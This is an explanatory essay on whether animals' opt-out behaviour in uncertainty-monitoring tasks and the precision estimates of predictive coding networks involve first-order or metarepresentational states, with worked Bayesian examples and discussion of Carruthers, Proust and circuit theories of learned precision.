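# Animal uncertainty monitoring and precision weighting: are precision estimates first-order?

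## The animal experiments and the terms of the dispute

Uncertainty monitoring is the ability to adjust behaviour to the chance of being wrong. Comparative psychologists, who study mental abilities across species, have looked for it since the 1990s in dolphins, monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons, mostly by giving an animal a hard test and a way to decline it. Some of the animals decline the trials they would probably get wrong, but it is less clear what this shows about their minds. A monkey that skips a hard trial may be thinking about its own doubt, or it may be thinking only about food and expecting neither answer to bring any.

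The general question is whether a system that responds to its own uncertainty must represent that uncertainty as a state of its own. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, explains the animals' choices without assuming that they represent their own minds. Joëlle Proust, a philosopher at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, holds that the animals do monitor their own cognition, but without thinking of it as cognition. The question also applies beyond animals. In predictive coding, which is both a theory of the brain and a way of building artificial networks, a network predicts its own input and learns from its mistakes. Many such networks also estimate how reliable their signals are, and these "precision estimates" also look like a response to uncertainty.

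### The opt-out task

Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004), in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, reviewed the early experiments, in which people, monkeys and one dolphin took tests of perception and memory. The experiments share a design with two essential features, which Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, set out: a mix of easy and difficult trials, and an extra response that lets the animal decline a trial. For a macaque at a screen, a typical trial runs like this:

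1. The screen shows something that the monkey has to classify, such as a box of lit pixels that is either sparse or dense, or a pair of lines of different lengths.
2. The monkey chooses one of two primary responses, for example "sparse" or "dense".
3. A correct choice brings a reward. A wrong choice brings a time-out, a short wait before the next trial can begin.
4. Instead of making a primary response, the monkey can select a third symbol. The next trial then starts at once, so the monkey gives up the chance of a reward on this trial and escapes the risk of a time-out.

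Researchers call choosing the third symbol an uncertainty response, or opting out. The name is best taken as a label for the behaviour only, because researchers disagree about what causes it.

This line of research began with a dolphin experiment that J. David Smith and others published in 1995. The dolphin heard a repeating tone and had to respond "High" if it was at 2,100 hertz and "Low" if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third response replaced the current trial with an easier one. The experimenters varied the difficulty to find the point at which the dolphin's choices between High and Low were no better than chance. It chose the third response most often at that point, when the tone was only 14 hertz below the High tone, about an eighth of a semitone. On easy trials the dolphin swam at the response paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, and on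 hard ones it slowed and wavered.

Most macaques opt out more often as the discrimination gets harder. People who take the tests have response curves very similar to the monkeys'.

A little arithmetic shows why this is sensible behaviour, and also why it is hard to interpret. Let *p* be the chance that a primary response is correct, *R* the value of the reward, *T* the cost of a time-out and *D* the value of moving on to the next trial. Answering is then worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*T* on average, and declining is worth *D*. Declining is the better choice whenever

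*p* < (*T* + *D*) / (*R* + *T*).

If the reward is worth 10, the time-out is worth −5 and moving on is worth 4, the animal should decline whenever *p*, its chance of being right, falls below 60%. To do this, it needs some internal quantity that rises and falls with *p*. That quantity could be an estimate about an action's result (how likely pressing "dense" is to bring food) or about the animal's own judgement (how likely it is to be correct). In the basic task, a correct judgement brings food and a wrong one does not, so the two estimates have the same value on every trial, and we cannot tell from the animal's choices which one it uses.

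Smith and colleagues concede a simpler possibility, that conditioning alone might have taught the dolphin to dislike and avoid the tones that had often ended in time-outs. Many laboratories make this harder to exclude by giving the animal a small reward for opting out, which could make that response attractive in itself. Researchers designed several later experiments with monkeys to address such explanations. By December 2024, there was a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, according to Subias, Katsu and Yamada's *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024). The evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear.

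That consensus does not settle the philosophical question. Subias and colleagues attribute the central difficulty to the psychologist Josef Perner, who distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal can be uncertain and behave accordingly without knowing that it is uncertain. Smith, Shields and Washburn concluded that the animals have a higher-level decision process that sets a criterion for when to answer, and that this process has functional parallels with human conscious thought. But setting a criterion is a matter of control, and a claim about control leaves open what the controlling states are about.

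### What a state is about

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, a monkey's percept of two lines represents their lengths. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content (what it represents), but the parties to this dispute mostly leave that problem aside. They accept that monkeys perceive, remember and expect things, and they argue over the content of the states that lead a monkey to opt out of a trial.

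Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, use two thoughts to illustrate the difference between first-order representation and metarepresentation. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order representation because it is about lines, rather than the system's own representations. "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a metarepresentation, a state that represents another representation, because it is about a state of the thinker's mind. It mentions the line only to specify what the thinker is uncertain about. A self-representing state represents itself. This is a stronger condition than metarepresentation, because a state can represent another state of the same system without representing itself.

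| Content of the state | What it is about | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| The left line is longer | Two lines | First-order |
| Pressing "dense" will probably end in a time-out | An action and its result | First-order |
| I weigh seven kilograms | The animal's body | First-order |
| I am uncertain whether the left line is longer | A judgement of the animal's | Metarepresentation |
| This very thought is doubtful | The thought itself | Self-representing |

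The word "self" misleads people in this debate, as the example of a thought about weight illustrates. An animal can represent itself, in the sense of its body or its place in a group, without representing any of its own mental states.

A metarepresentation need not be sophisticated. Carruthers and Williams give the example of someone in a forest who sees a shadowy shape, which is in fact a bear, and thinks "that might be dangerous". The thought is about a bear, although the thinker does not recognise it as one. In the same way, an animal could in principle have a state about its own uncertainty without having the concept of uncertainty, or could register its own cognitive processes much as vision registers colour. They do not think that monkeys in opt-out tasks do either, but they insist that both would count as representing one's own cognition.

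Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, uses a narrower definition, on which a metarepresentation is about the meaning of a first-order representation, and forming one takes concepts, including a concept of oneself. If animals monitor their cognition without concepts of mental states, they have no metarepresentations in this sense, but they might still have some in the wider sense that Carruthers and Williams allow. Proust argues that the evaluations that guide ordinary metacognition bear on first-order states without referring to them, because they rely on cues such as how long a process takes. The dispute depends partly on whether one state can bear on another in this way without representing it.

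### Three meanings of "second-order"

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. "Higher order" appears in the title of *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) and "second-order errors" in that of *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (2023), while *Engineering Sentience* (2025) describes "second-order networks". The literature uses such terms for at least three things that a reader could easily mistake for one: a position in a chain of control, a statistic of spread, and a kind of content.

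A process can be second-order because it regulates another process. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, calls such processes executive. They direct attention, resolve conflicts and manage working memory, the small store of information that a mind keeps active for current use. He complains that Smith and other comparative psychologists use "metacognition" both for executive processes and for metarepresentation, and he urges them to drop the word. The Greek prefix doesn't support the confusion either. Proust passes on the observation that "meta-" meant "after", "over" or "between" in ancient Greek, not "about".

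Attention is the standard example of control without metarepresentation. It strengthens some perceptual signals and weakens others, yet, as Carruthers and Williams point out, nobody counts it as thinking about perception. They add a case in which one process both monitors and controls another. Part of the attentional system monitors percepts and memories outside the current focus and directs attention to any that seem relevant. It responds to what they represent, such as a snake in the grass, and doesn't need to represent the percept of the snake.

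Memory tests allow the same reading. A person might say "I took the test because I could remember the picture", which mentions a memory. Carruthers suggests that the decision could follow a simpler rule: take the test only if such-and-such was on the screen, and otherwise decline. Following this rule requires an available memory image, but the rule itself is about what was on the screen. Carruthers seems right about what control requires, but this does not prove that monkeys follow the simpler rule.

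The second-order networks in *Engineering Sentience* are a harder case. They estimate the probability that another network's output is true. Designers can train them on known right answers. Without such answers, a second-order network can learn to predict the other network's upcoming representations from its past ones, and give less credence to those it predicted badly. These estimates are clearly described as being about representations, but the network's position does not guarantee that they have that content. Suppose the lower network outputs "cat" and the upper one outputs 0.7. The number could mean "this output is 70% likely to be true" or "there is a 70% chance of a cat". The same ambiguity affects *p* in the opt-out task, and resolving it requires a theory of what determines a state's content, which a wiring diagram does not provide.

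In statistics, "second-order" describes quantities built from squares, such as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one saw cuts boards to 99 or 101 centimetres equally often, and another cuts them to 90 or 110. Both average 100 centimetres, but the variance is 1 for the first saw and 100 for the second. A carpenter who picks the steadier saw relies on an estimate of variance, and that estimate is about the boards, not any belief, percept or other representation. A state can therefore be second-order in the statistical sense and first-order in what it represents.

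The "second-order errors" in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* belong to this statistical family. A second-order error is the difference between the squared error a network predicts and the actual squared error. If the network predicts a squared error of 4 and the actual value is 9, the second-order error is 5. "Variance error" is a less misleading name, since "second-order" refers to the squaring and doesn't specify what the squared quantity is about.

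Carruthers and Williams use "higher-order" only for states that are about other states, which is the sense that matters for the question about animals. Neither control nor spread implies that a state is higher-order in this sense, and a higher-order state need not control anything, as when a person reflects idly on a doubt. This is one reason why human testimony is weaker evidence than it seems. People who take the animal tests say that they opted out because they knew they were unsure. Carruthers and Williams argue that these people may be interpreting their own behaviour after the event, and that even if they were aware of the doubt at the time, the doubt alone could have produced the choice.

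### Why precision estimates raise the same question

Precision is the inverse of variance, so the steadier saw has a precision of 1 and the other a precision of 0.01. In a predictive coding network, a precision estimate determines how much each prediction error, the difference between what the network predicted and what it received, changes the network's estimates. A precision estimate is second-order in two of the three senses, because it regulates other signals and is a statistic of spread. Whether it also represents another representation is a separate question. The works by Carruthers and Proust discussed here are about animals and people, so any conclusion about precision drawn from their arguments is an inference.

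Some features of these networks favour a first-order reading. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, notes that at the lowest level of a network the variance of the prediction errors is closely related to the variance of the data. A precision estimate at that level could therefore be about how noisy the input is, just as the carpenter's estimate is about boards. The review also describes models in which precision weighting reproduces findings on human attention, including those from the Posner task, in which a cue indicates where a target is likely to appear. If precision weighting is a form of attention, Carruthers and Williams's verdict on attention would seem to apply to it too.

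The case is less simple higher in the network, where a prediction error is the difference between one layer's activity and what another layer predicted. There the network estimates the spread of errors between its own internal states. One could say that the estimate is about those states and is therefore a metarepresentation, or that it is still about the world and concerns how much the causes that the layer stands for tend to vary.

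Whether precision estimates are first-order matters for some theories of consciousness, which tie it to particular kinds of content. David Rosenthal's higher-order theory holds that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in that state. Self-representational theories, defended by Uriah Kriegel among others, hold that a conscious state represents itself along with whatever else it represents. A first-order precision estimate would not meet either condition. An estimate that represented the network's error signals would be a metarepresentation, which brings it closer to Rosenthal's condition, but it would not meet the self-representational one because it would represent the errors and not itself.

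## How precision weighting works and how a network learns precision

The simplest case has one quantity to estimate and one noisy signal about it. Suppose a network's current estimate, or prior, is 10 and a signal of 14 arrives, so the prediction error is 4. The network could stay at 10, move to 14, or stop somewhere in between. If the uncertainty about both numbers follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), probability theory gives the exact fraction of the error to correct, which depends only on the two precisions.

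### The precision-weighted update

Let *m* be the prior and πₚ its precision, and let *u* be the signal and πₛ its precision. (The symbol π stands for precision here, not for 3.14.) The most probable value *x* is the one that minimises

½[πₚ(*x* − *m*)² + πₛ(*u* − *x*)²].

The two terms penalise distance from the prior and distance from the signal, each in proportion to its precision. At the minimum the slope is zero, so πₚ(*x* − *m*) = πₛ(*u* − *x*). Solving for *x* gives

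*x* = *m* + (*u* − *m*) × πₛ / (πₚ + πₛ).

The new estimate is the prior estimate plus the gain times the prediction error. The gain is the signal's share of the total precision. If the prior estimate is 10 and the signal is 14, the prediction error is 4. With a prior precision of 1 and a signal precision of 3, the gain is 3/4 and the estimate moves to 13. If the signal's precision is only 1/3, the gain is 1/4 and the estimate moves to 11.

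A network of simple parts can find this balance. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, imagines an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, where the light is the square of the size plus some noise. The animal expects a size of 3 and sees a light of 2, which alone would suggest a size of about 1.4. One node holds the current estimate, and two error nodes move it, one towards the prior and the other towards the signal. Each error node also inhibits itself through a connection whose strength is the corresponding variance. This divides the raw error by the variance, which is equivalent to multiplying it by the precision. With both variances at 1, the estimate settles at about 1.6.

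Settling usually takes about 32 to 128 steps, according to Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026). In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, they derive a network that reaches its estimate in a single sweep and also tracks the estimate's precision. In the example with a gain of 3/4, the new estimate has a precision of 1 + 3 = 4. This sum doesn't include the prediction error, so the network would be equally certain after a signal of 14 or 140. A network needs some further mechanism for surprises to make it less certain.

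### Learning precision from squared errors

So far the precisions have been given in advance. A network can also learn them from its own errors. For a single error ε with precision π, the cost to minimise is

*F* = ½(πε² − ln π).

The first term increases the penalty for errors when precision is high. If the network minimized this term alone, it could remove the penalty by setting π to zero and ignoring every signal. The term −ln π prevents this because it grows without limit as π approaches zero.

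The slope of *F* with respect to π is ½(ε² − 1/π). To reduce *F*, the network changes π in proportion to the negative of this slope, ½(1/π − ε²). The term in brackets, the variance error, is the expected squared error, 1/π, minus the actual squared error, ε². When errors are larger than expected, the variance error is negative and π falls. On average, π stops changing when 1/π equals the average squared error.

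Suppose that π starts at 1, so that the expected squared error is 1, and that the squared errors in fact average 4. The average push on π is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. Precision keeps falling until 1/π = 4, which means π = 0.25. The average cost is lowest at that point:

| Precision π | Expected squared error 1/π | Average cost *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.35 |

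This changes the next update. Suppose the prior is 10, with a precision of 1, and the signal is 14. Before learning, the estimate would have moved to 12. After learning, the gain is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the estimate moves only to 10.8.

A single trial gives a poor estimate of variance, so the network has to learn in small steps. Bogacz simulated 1,000 trials with an input variance of 2, and the learned variance approached 2 and stayed near it. For a single feature, at least, his learning rule needs only information available at the synapse. When there are several features with correlated errors, the basic rule for one synapse depends on the strengths of other synapses, so he adds inhibitory neurons to remove this dependence.

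The rule responds to the size of the errors, whatever causes them. A signal that varies around a correct prediction can produce an average squared error of 4, but so can a constant signal of 14 that the network always predicts to be 12. Precision falls to 0.25 in both cases. If the network also learns to predict better, the second kind of error shrinks and the remaining errors mostly reflect noise. Early in training, though, a low precision estimate may reflect bad predictions more than a noisy signal.

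### A circuit theory of learned precision

In Bogacz's model a synapse stores the variance, so the variance is the same whatever the animal is looking at. But reliability depends on circumstances, and vision deserves less weight in the dark than in daylight. In *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, Granier and colleagues propose how the cortex could handle this. Each area sends the area below it a predicted value and an estimate of how reliable that prediction is. It computes both from its own current activity, through separate sets of synapses. Granier and colleagues call the reliability estimate "confidence", but it is a precision, and they say that it differs from a feeling of confidence.

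Precision affects an area's activity in two ways. The area multiplies each error from below by the precision of the prediction it sent down, then divides the total by the precision of the prediction it received from above. An area that recognises trees might give more weight to errors about shape than colour, because trees vary less in shape. It would give less weight to all errors from below when the animal is in a forest, where trees are almost certain. With only one level, this settles at the same answer as the formula above, since 13 is the prior of 10 plus 3/1 times the remaining error of 1.

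The variance error trains the synapses that produce the reliability estimate. Each of them changes in proportion to the variance error and to the activity of the neuron that sends the signal. Synapses from silent neurons do not change, so a network can learn one precision for daylight and another for darkness. Variance errors also travel up to the higher area and change its activity at once, as ordinary prediction errors do. (Whether they are metarepresentations is a separate question.)

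Granier and colleagues derive the equations for activity and learning from a cost that adds up *F* over all the areas. They assume that uncertainty is bell-shaped, that the areas form a strict hierarchy in which each predicts only the one below, and that the errors of different features are uncorrelated. The derivation shows how a cortex that minimised this cost would behave, but it can't show whether the real cortex minimises it.

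They also ran three kinds of simulation, all of them on small artificial problems:

- **Learning precision.** Two areas of 100 neurons each learned the correct variances for several classes of input. In more complex settings the learning rule needed an addition that kept precision positive.
- **Combining a prior with noisy data.** The network's estimates approximated those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The simulation supplied the correct precision synapses from the start, so it tested the use of precision and not the learning of it.
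- **Telling classes apart by their spread.** Two classes of points had the same centre, but one had a variance of 3 and the other a variance of 1/3. An ordinary predictive coding network could not separate them, because it predicted the same point for both. The network with variance errors could, since a point far from the centre fits the wide class better.

The mapping onto real neurons is still a prediction. The theory assigns precision signals to two types of inhibitory neuron (which express the proteins VIP and somatostatin), the size of the errors to basket cells, and variance errors to a class of pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex. One proposed test uses two contexts that differ only in spread, such as angles of 38, 40 and 42 degrees in one and 10, 40 and 70 in the other. Both average 40, so an animal that can tell them apart must be using the variability. The theory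 predicts that variance errors will appear and drive its inference about which context it is in. Parts of the proposed wiring are also implausible. It relies on one-to-one connections between particular cells, and variance errors would somehow have to reach the synapses on the inhibitory neurons that they are supposed to train.

*Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits* (Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues, 2025) gives a companion theory of how uncertainty should change the responses of neurons that signal errors. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability*, Leonardon, Kasavica and colleagues (2025) played mice sounds followed by touches of either fixed or variable strength. Variability affected the responses to stronger-than-expected and weaker-than-expected touches differently. This is evidence that variability changes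 error signals in single neurons, as any theory of precision weighting requires, but much weaker evidence for a separate population of cells that signals variance errors.

### Fixed, computed and inferred precision

Baskakovs and colleagues report that the large majority of predictive coding networks for machine learning do not estimate precision. These networks keep every precision fixed at 1, as in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026). Such a network has no variance errors and no estimate of its own reliability, so the dispute over what precision estimates represent does not apply to it.

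A learned precision can still be constant from moment to moment, as in Bogacz's model, where it changes only over many trials. *Reclaiming saliency*, a paper on perception in robots, separates the instant control of gain from the slower learning that improves this control. Granier's theory includes both. The network computes a prediction's precision from activity in the higher area, which reflects the current input, so precision changes as soon as that activity changes. The synapses that compute precision adapt slowly.

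In a third kind of model, precision depends on a variable that the network has to infer. Weber, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, describe models in which a higher-level variable can set the value of a lower one, its level of noise or its volatility, which is how fast it tends to change. Volatility works by making old estimates go stale. Before each new signal, the network adds the expected amount of change to the variance of its old estimate:

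new prior precision = 1 / (1/old precision + expected change).

Take a prior of 10 and a signal of 14, each with a precision of 1. If expected change adds 1 to the prior's variance, the prior's precision drops to 0.5, the gain is 2/3 and the estimate moves to about 12.7. If it adds 3, the precision drops to 0.25, the gain is 0.8 and the estimate moves to 13.2. A network therefore learns faster from each signal when expected change is higher. Higher expected noise has the opposite effect because it lowers the signal's precision instead of the prior's.

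The network's estimate of volatility has its own mean and precision, and squared prediction errors revise it. Surprises can therefore make the network less certain, which they could not do under the one-level update. The volatility update is harder to get right than the others. The original equations sometimes produced a negative precision, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* (Mathys, Legrand and colleagues, 2026) replaced the approximation that caused this.

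It is not yet clear whether inferring precision improves artificial networks. On a standard set of clothing images, Baskakovs and colleagues reached 87% accuracy with eight hidden layers, against 78% for an ordinary predictive coding network of the same size. But they switched off volatility learning for that comparison, and the two networks compute their updates differently. In a more direct test, where 16-layer networks had to separate four interleaved spirals, fixed precision gave better accuracy than inferred precision. The inferred precisions had grown by several orders of magnitude and drifted apart between layers, which unbalanced the learning.

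### Attention as expected precision

A higher gain gives a signal more influence, as attention does. Harriet Feldman and Karl Friston proposed in 2010 that attention is the adjustment of expected precision, and the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have defended this idea. In the Posner task, people learn to rely on a cue, such as an arrow pointing to one side of the screen. The arrow raises the expected precision of errors from that side, so when the target appears there, its error has a larger gain and the person detects it sooner. Bogacz's model would produce the same effect by lowering the variance stored for the attended feature. To explain why loud noises and flashes draw attention, defenders say that people have a standing expectation that large, sudden errors are reliable.

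The account of attention is not an essential part of predictive processing, the theory that extends predictive coding to the whole mind. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, include precision weighting among the theory's core features, but not the account of attention. Brain recordings give the account some support. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, compared models of magnetic recordings and concluded that changes in the gain of certain pyramidal cells almost certainly contribute to the responses. This is good evidence that gain changes, but it could also change for reasons other than expected reliability.

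Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, argue that it does. Their main example is a person who walks past a house where a Doberman once rushed at the fence. The dog is seldom in the yard, yet the person checks the fence every time because the dog was frightening, not because they expect a reliable signal there. Potential harm can have the same effect. Rustling in the grass of a windy savannah is probably the wind, but ignoring a lion could be fatal. Rewards can also have this effect. If pressing a button at the right moment wins $1,000 only 1% of the time, people will probably still concentrate. The expected winnings are $10 per press, compared with $0.90 for a far more predictable button that pays $1 on 90% of presses.

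In *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, Ransom and Fazelpour gave an earlier version of the objection, in which the dog is outside one time in twenty. Hohwy replied that if the person knew for certain that it came out every twentieth day, there would be no reason to look on the other nineteen. He argues that people look because they are unsure when it will appear, and that a hierarchy of precision estimates can represent this uncertainty as volatility. *A World Unto Itself*, a paper on human communication, supports a different reply because it separates precision weighting from the choice of where to look. On this view, people look where they expect to learn most, and precision determines how much weight to give to what they find.

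Both replies explain why someone might check an uncertain location, but not why the person checks for the Doberman rather than for a harmless cat that comes and goes just as unpredictably. Hohwy adds that an agent can learn that overlooking a dangerous dog has bad consequences, and that in the theory, preferences are expectations about which states the agent will occupy. Ransom and colleagues answer that this works only where the outcomes that matter are also the probable ones. They suspect that attention needs two separate quantities, expected precision and expected value.

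Experiments show that things once associated with a reward go on attracting attention after the reward has stopped. Ransom and colleagues acknowledge that this research has not directly examined what precision people expected, so it does not settle whether expected precision alone drives attention. Their examples still seem to be a serious problem for the view that it does, but not for the weaker claim that expected precision is one of several influences on gain. If gain also depends on what is at stake, a large gain does not by itself show that the brain expects a signal to be reliable. The opt-out task has the same ambiguity, since an animal may decline a trial because it is likely to be wrong or because the penalty for being wrong is large.

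## The first-order explanation: strength of belief, gating and risk

Researchers at first explained opting out in one of two ways. Either the animals were responding to their own uncertainty, or they had learned by association to avoid particular stimuli. Carruthers (2004), in *Monitoring without metacognition*, argued that there was a third possibility, in which an animal opts out by weighing its beliefs and desires. This involves more than association, but none of those beliefs and desires are about the animal's own mind.

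Carruthers has revised this explanation several times, but he has never been sceptical about animal intelligence. He and Williams accept that monkeys, apes and some birds make flexible decisions under executive control. They base their case on research into human decisions, which they read as suggesting that people don't need to think about their own uncertainty in such tasks either.

### Weak beliefs and strong desires

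The fullest early version, from 2008, relies on the idea that beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, set out its central example, in which a monkey sees a box of pixels that is hard to classify. Six states bear on whether it presses "dense":

| In favour of pressing "dense" | Against pressing "dense" |
|---|---|
| Strong belief: if the box is dense, pressing "dense" brings food | Strong belief: if the box is sparse, pressing "dense" brings a time-out |
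| Weak belief: the box is dense | Weak belief: the box is sparse |
| Strong desire: food | Strong desire: no time-out |

The monkey's beliefs about the box are weak, so it has a weak desire to press "dense" and a weak desire not to. The "sparse" key creates the same conflict, so even a weak desire to press a third symbol, which carries no penalty, is enough for the monkey to choose it. All six states are about pixels, keys, food and waiting. None is about the weakness of a belief, although that weakness affects what the monkey does.

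Comstock and Bauer accept this explanation with one amendment, which they call Unity. The six states must belong to a single animal and be available to it together. If one monkey had the three states on the left and another had the three on the right, neither would feel any conflict. The amendment seems correct, but it doesn't favour either side because, as Comstock and Bauer point out, an animal that thought about its own beliefs would need the same unity.

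### A worked example

To see how much this kind of explanation can account for, suppose that the monkey's percept of the box is a number *x*, positive if the box looks dense and negative if it looks sparse. The percept equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If the monkey has no prior reason to expect one true value over another, the probability that the box is dense is Φ(*x*), the share of the standard normal distribution below *x*. This probability is the strength of the monkey's belief that the box is dense.

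A correct answer is worth 1, an error −1 and opting out 0.2. The average values of the two keys are then

value of "dense" = Φ(*x*) − (1 − Φ(*x*)) = 2Φ(*x*) − 1

value of "sparse" = 1 − 2Φ(*x*).

The monkey picks the option with the highest value. It opts out when both keys are worth less than 0.2, which happens when Φ(*x*) is between 0.4 and 0.6, that is, when *x* is between about −0.25 and 0.25.

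| Percept *x* | Belief in "dense" | Value of "dense" | Value of "sparse" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.68 | "Sparse" |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Opt out |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Opt out |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.24 | "Dense" |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.68 | "Dense" |

Over many trials, this monkey behaves much like a real one. It opts out on 20% of trials when the true value is exactly on the boundary, 12% when it is one unit away and 3% when it is two units away. It is also more accurate when it can opt out. For a box one unit from the boundary, it is right 84% of the time if it has to answer every trial, but 88% of the time on the trials it chooses to answer.

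Researchers once took this combination as a sign of metacognition. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, describe a standard the field had used since 1999: an animal should decline more tests as they get harder, and do better on tests it chose than on tests it had to take. In 2008 Smith and others showed that an even simpler model could meet this standard. In their model, each primary response is strongest for the easiest stimuli and weakens towards the middle of the range, the opt-out response has the same modest strength on every trial, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. Crystal and Foote accept that this model explains their results with rats.

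Nothing in the worked example represents the monkey's belief. Φ(*x*) is the strength of a belief about the box, and the two values are about pressing keys. To represent the belief, the monkey would need another state with content such as "my belief that the box is dense has a strength of 0.54", and it could choose just as well without one. As in the basic task, it could also arrive at 0.54 by estimating how likely its own judgement is to be right, but it doesn't need such an estimate to opt out at the right times.

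### The gatekeeper and the objection to it

The calculation depends on a third option with a value of its own, but animals also hesitate and look for more information when they have no safe symbol to choose. To explain this, Carruthers added a gatekeeping mechanism in 2008. It operates when competing plans are "too close to one another in strength" (quoted in Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009, *Metacognition is prior*). The animal then gathers information instead of acting on whichever plan is strongest at that moment.

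In the worked example, the values of the two keys differ by 0.16 when *x* is 0.1 and by 0.47 when *x* is 0.3. A gatekeeper that blocked both keys whenever the difference was below 0.4 would lead to the same choices as comparing each key with an opt-out value of 0.2. The choices would differ if the experimenter changed the reward so that opting out was worth 0.4. A monkey that compares values should then opt out whenever *x* is within about 0.52 of zero, while a gatekeeper with a fixed threshold would still block both keys on the same trials as before.

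Couchman and colleagues object that the gatekeeper is itself metacognitive. They concede that first-order models can explain some of the animal findings, though they think later experiments have ruled such models out. They argue that the gatekeeper assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition can produce a correct response, and that it changes the animal's strategy from answering to searching or declining. They say this is just what psychologists mean by metacognition, so Carruthers has accepted metacognition under another name.

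Carruthers's later distinction between two concepts of metacognition supplies an answer. The gatekeeper is metacognitive in the executive sense because it regulates other processes, but this does not make it metarepresentational. Carruthers could accept everything Couchman and colleagues say about its role and still deny that it represents the plans it holds back.

A mechanical comparison supports Carruthers. Suppose two teams pull a heavy sledge in opposite directions. Friction keeps the sledge still until one team pulls much harder than the other. Whether it moves depends on the difference between the two forces, but nothing in the sledge represents either force. Plans could compete in a similar way, with action starting only when one plan is much stronger than the others. If a stalemate triggered a search, the animal would behave as Carruthers describes without assessing its plans.

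Much therefore depends on whether the gatekeeper responds to how close the plans are in strength or to the chance of being correct. Couchman and colleagues describe it as assessing correctness, but the passage they quote mentions only strength. Suppose an animal knows that two bushes hold equally good berries, so it can't choose wrongly. A mechanism that responded only to closeness would still make it hesitate, while one that assessed correctness would let it eat at once. If animals hesitated over hard discriminations but never over equally good options, that would count against a gatekeeper that responds only to closeness. It would still not show that animals represent their own judgements, since they could be estimating how likely each action is to bring food.

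### Feelings and risk

The 2008 version left out emotion, and Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie added it in 2012. Carruthers summarises how a hard trial goes on this account:

1. The animal rehearses an action in working memory. For example, it imagines pressing "dense".
2. It appraises the action in the light of what it knows about the task, and the action seems unlikely to succeed.
3. The appraisal produces a bad feeling about the action.
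4. The action now seems like a poor option, so the animal chooses something else.

On this account, the feeling is about pressing the key, not about the image of pressing it or the animal's doubt. It is like the reluctance someone feels when looking at a rickety bridge. This matters for the dispute because a "feeling of uncertainty" sounds like a feeling about one's own mind.

Carruthers adds that rehearsal would explain why monkeys make less use of the uncertainty response when a second task competes for their attention, since rehearsal takes up working memory. This is only modest support for his account, because thinking about one's own uncertainty would presumably take up working memory too, so a metarepresentational account makes the same prediction. He also suggests that people who have difficulty representing mental states should still opt out at the right times, even if they judge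 their own uncertainty poorly. This is a better test, and Nicholson and colleagues later reported this pattern in autistic adults.

By 2019 the emphasis had moved to risk. Carruthers and Williams suggest that macaques, like people who decide without talking themselves through a problem, imagine the likely outcome of each option and respond to how good or bad it seems. On a hard trial, either primary response could lead to a boring time-out, so opting out with the third symbol seems better. They also cite capuchins, which rarely opted out in the standard task but began to do so when guessing became riskier.

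Risk depends on the stakes as well as on the chance of failure. In the worked example, if the penalty for an error is 3 instead of 1, the monkey should opt out unless it is at least 80% sure of the answer, which means whenever *x* is within about 0.84 of zero. It then opts out far more often, although its percepts are no noisier and its beliefs no weaker. The animal's awareness of its own uncertainty would not explain this change by itself, but it could do so in combination with the stakes. Sensitivity to stakes therefore supports risk appraisal without ruling out metarepresentation.

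Carruthers and Williams also argue from evolution. People judge their own thinking with only modest accuracy, and the ability develops late in childhood and varies between cultures. If our monkey-like ancestors had already had some metacognition, natural selection should have improved it, because human life depends so heavily on learning and on reasoning with others. Carruthers and Williams consider the objection that people also learn exact arithmetic slowly, even though researchers agree that many animals have a rough sense of number. They reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, too recent for much selection, whereas learning from others is ancient.

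They present the argument as only an initial consideration. That seems fair, because the argument concerns people's explicit judgements about their own knowledge. An older kind of monitoring could be quick and accurate without improving those judgements if its signals guided action but were hard to put into words.

### Questions instead of a desire for knowledge

The evidence includes information-seeking as well as opting out. Monkeys that know food is in one of two places, but not which, will often look before they choose. A person who did this might say, "I looked because I didn't know where it was and wanted to find out." On that explanation, the person has a belief about their own ignorance and a desire for knowledge, both of which are metarepresentations.

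Carruthers and Williams think that curiosity is first-order even in people. They describe it as a "questioning attitude", a motivating state whose content is a question and not a statement. Suppose that a hungry bird tries to remember where it stored food and fails. The failure triggers a state with the content *where food is*, which motivates the bird to forage until it acquires a belief that answers the question, such as *the food is under that log*. Both the question and the answer are about food.

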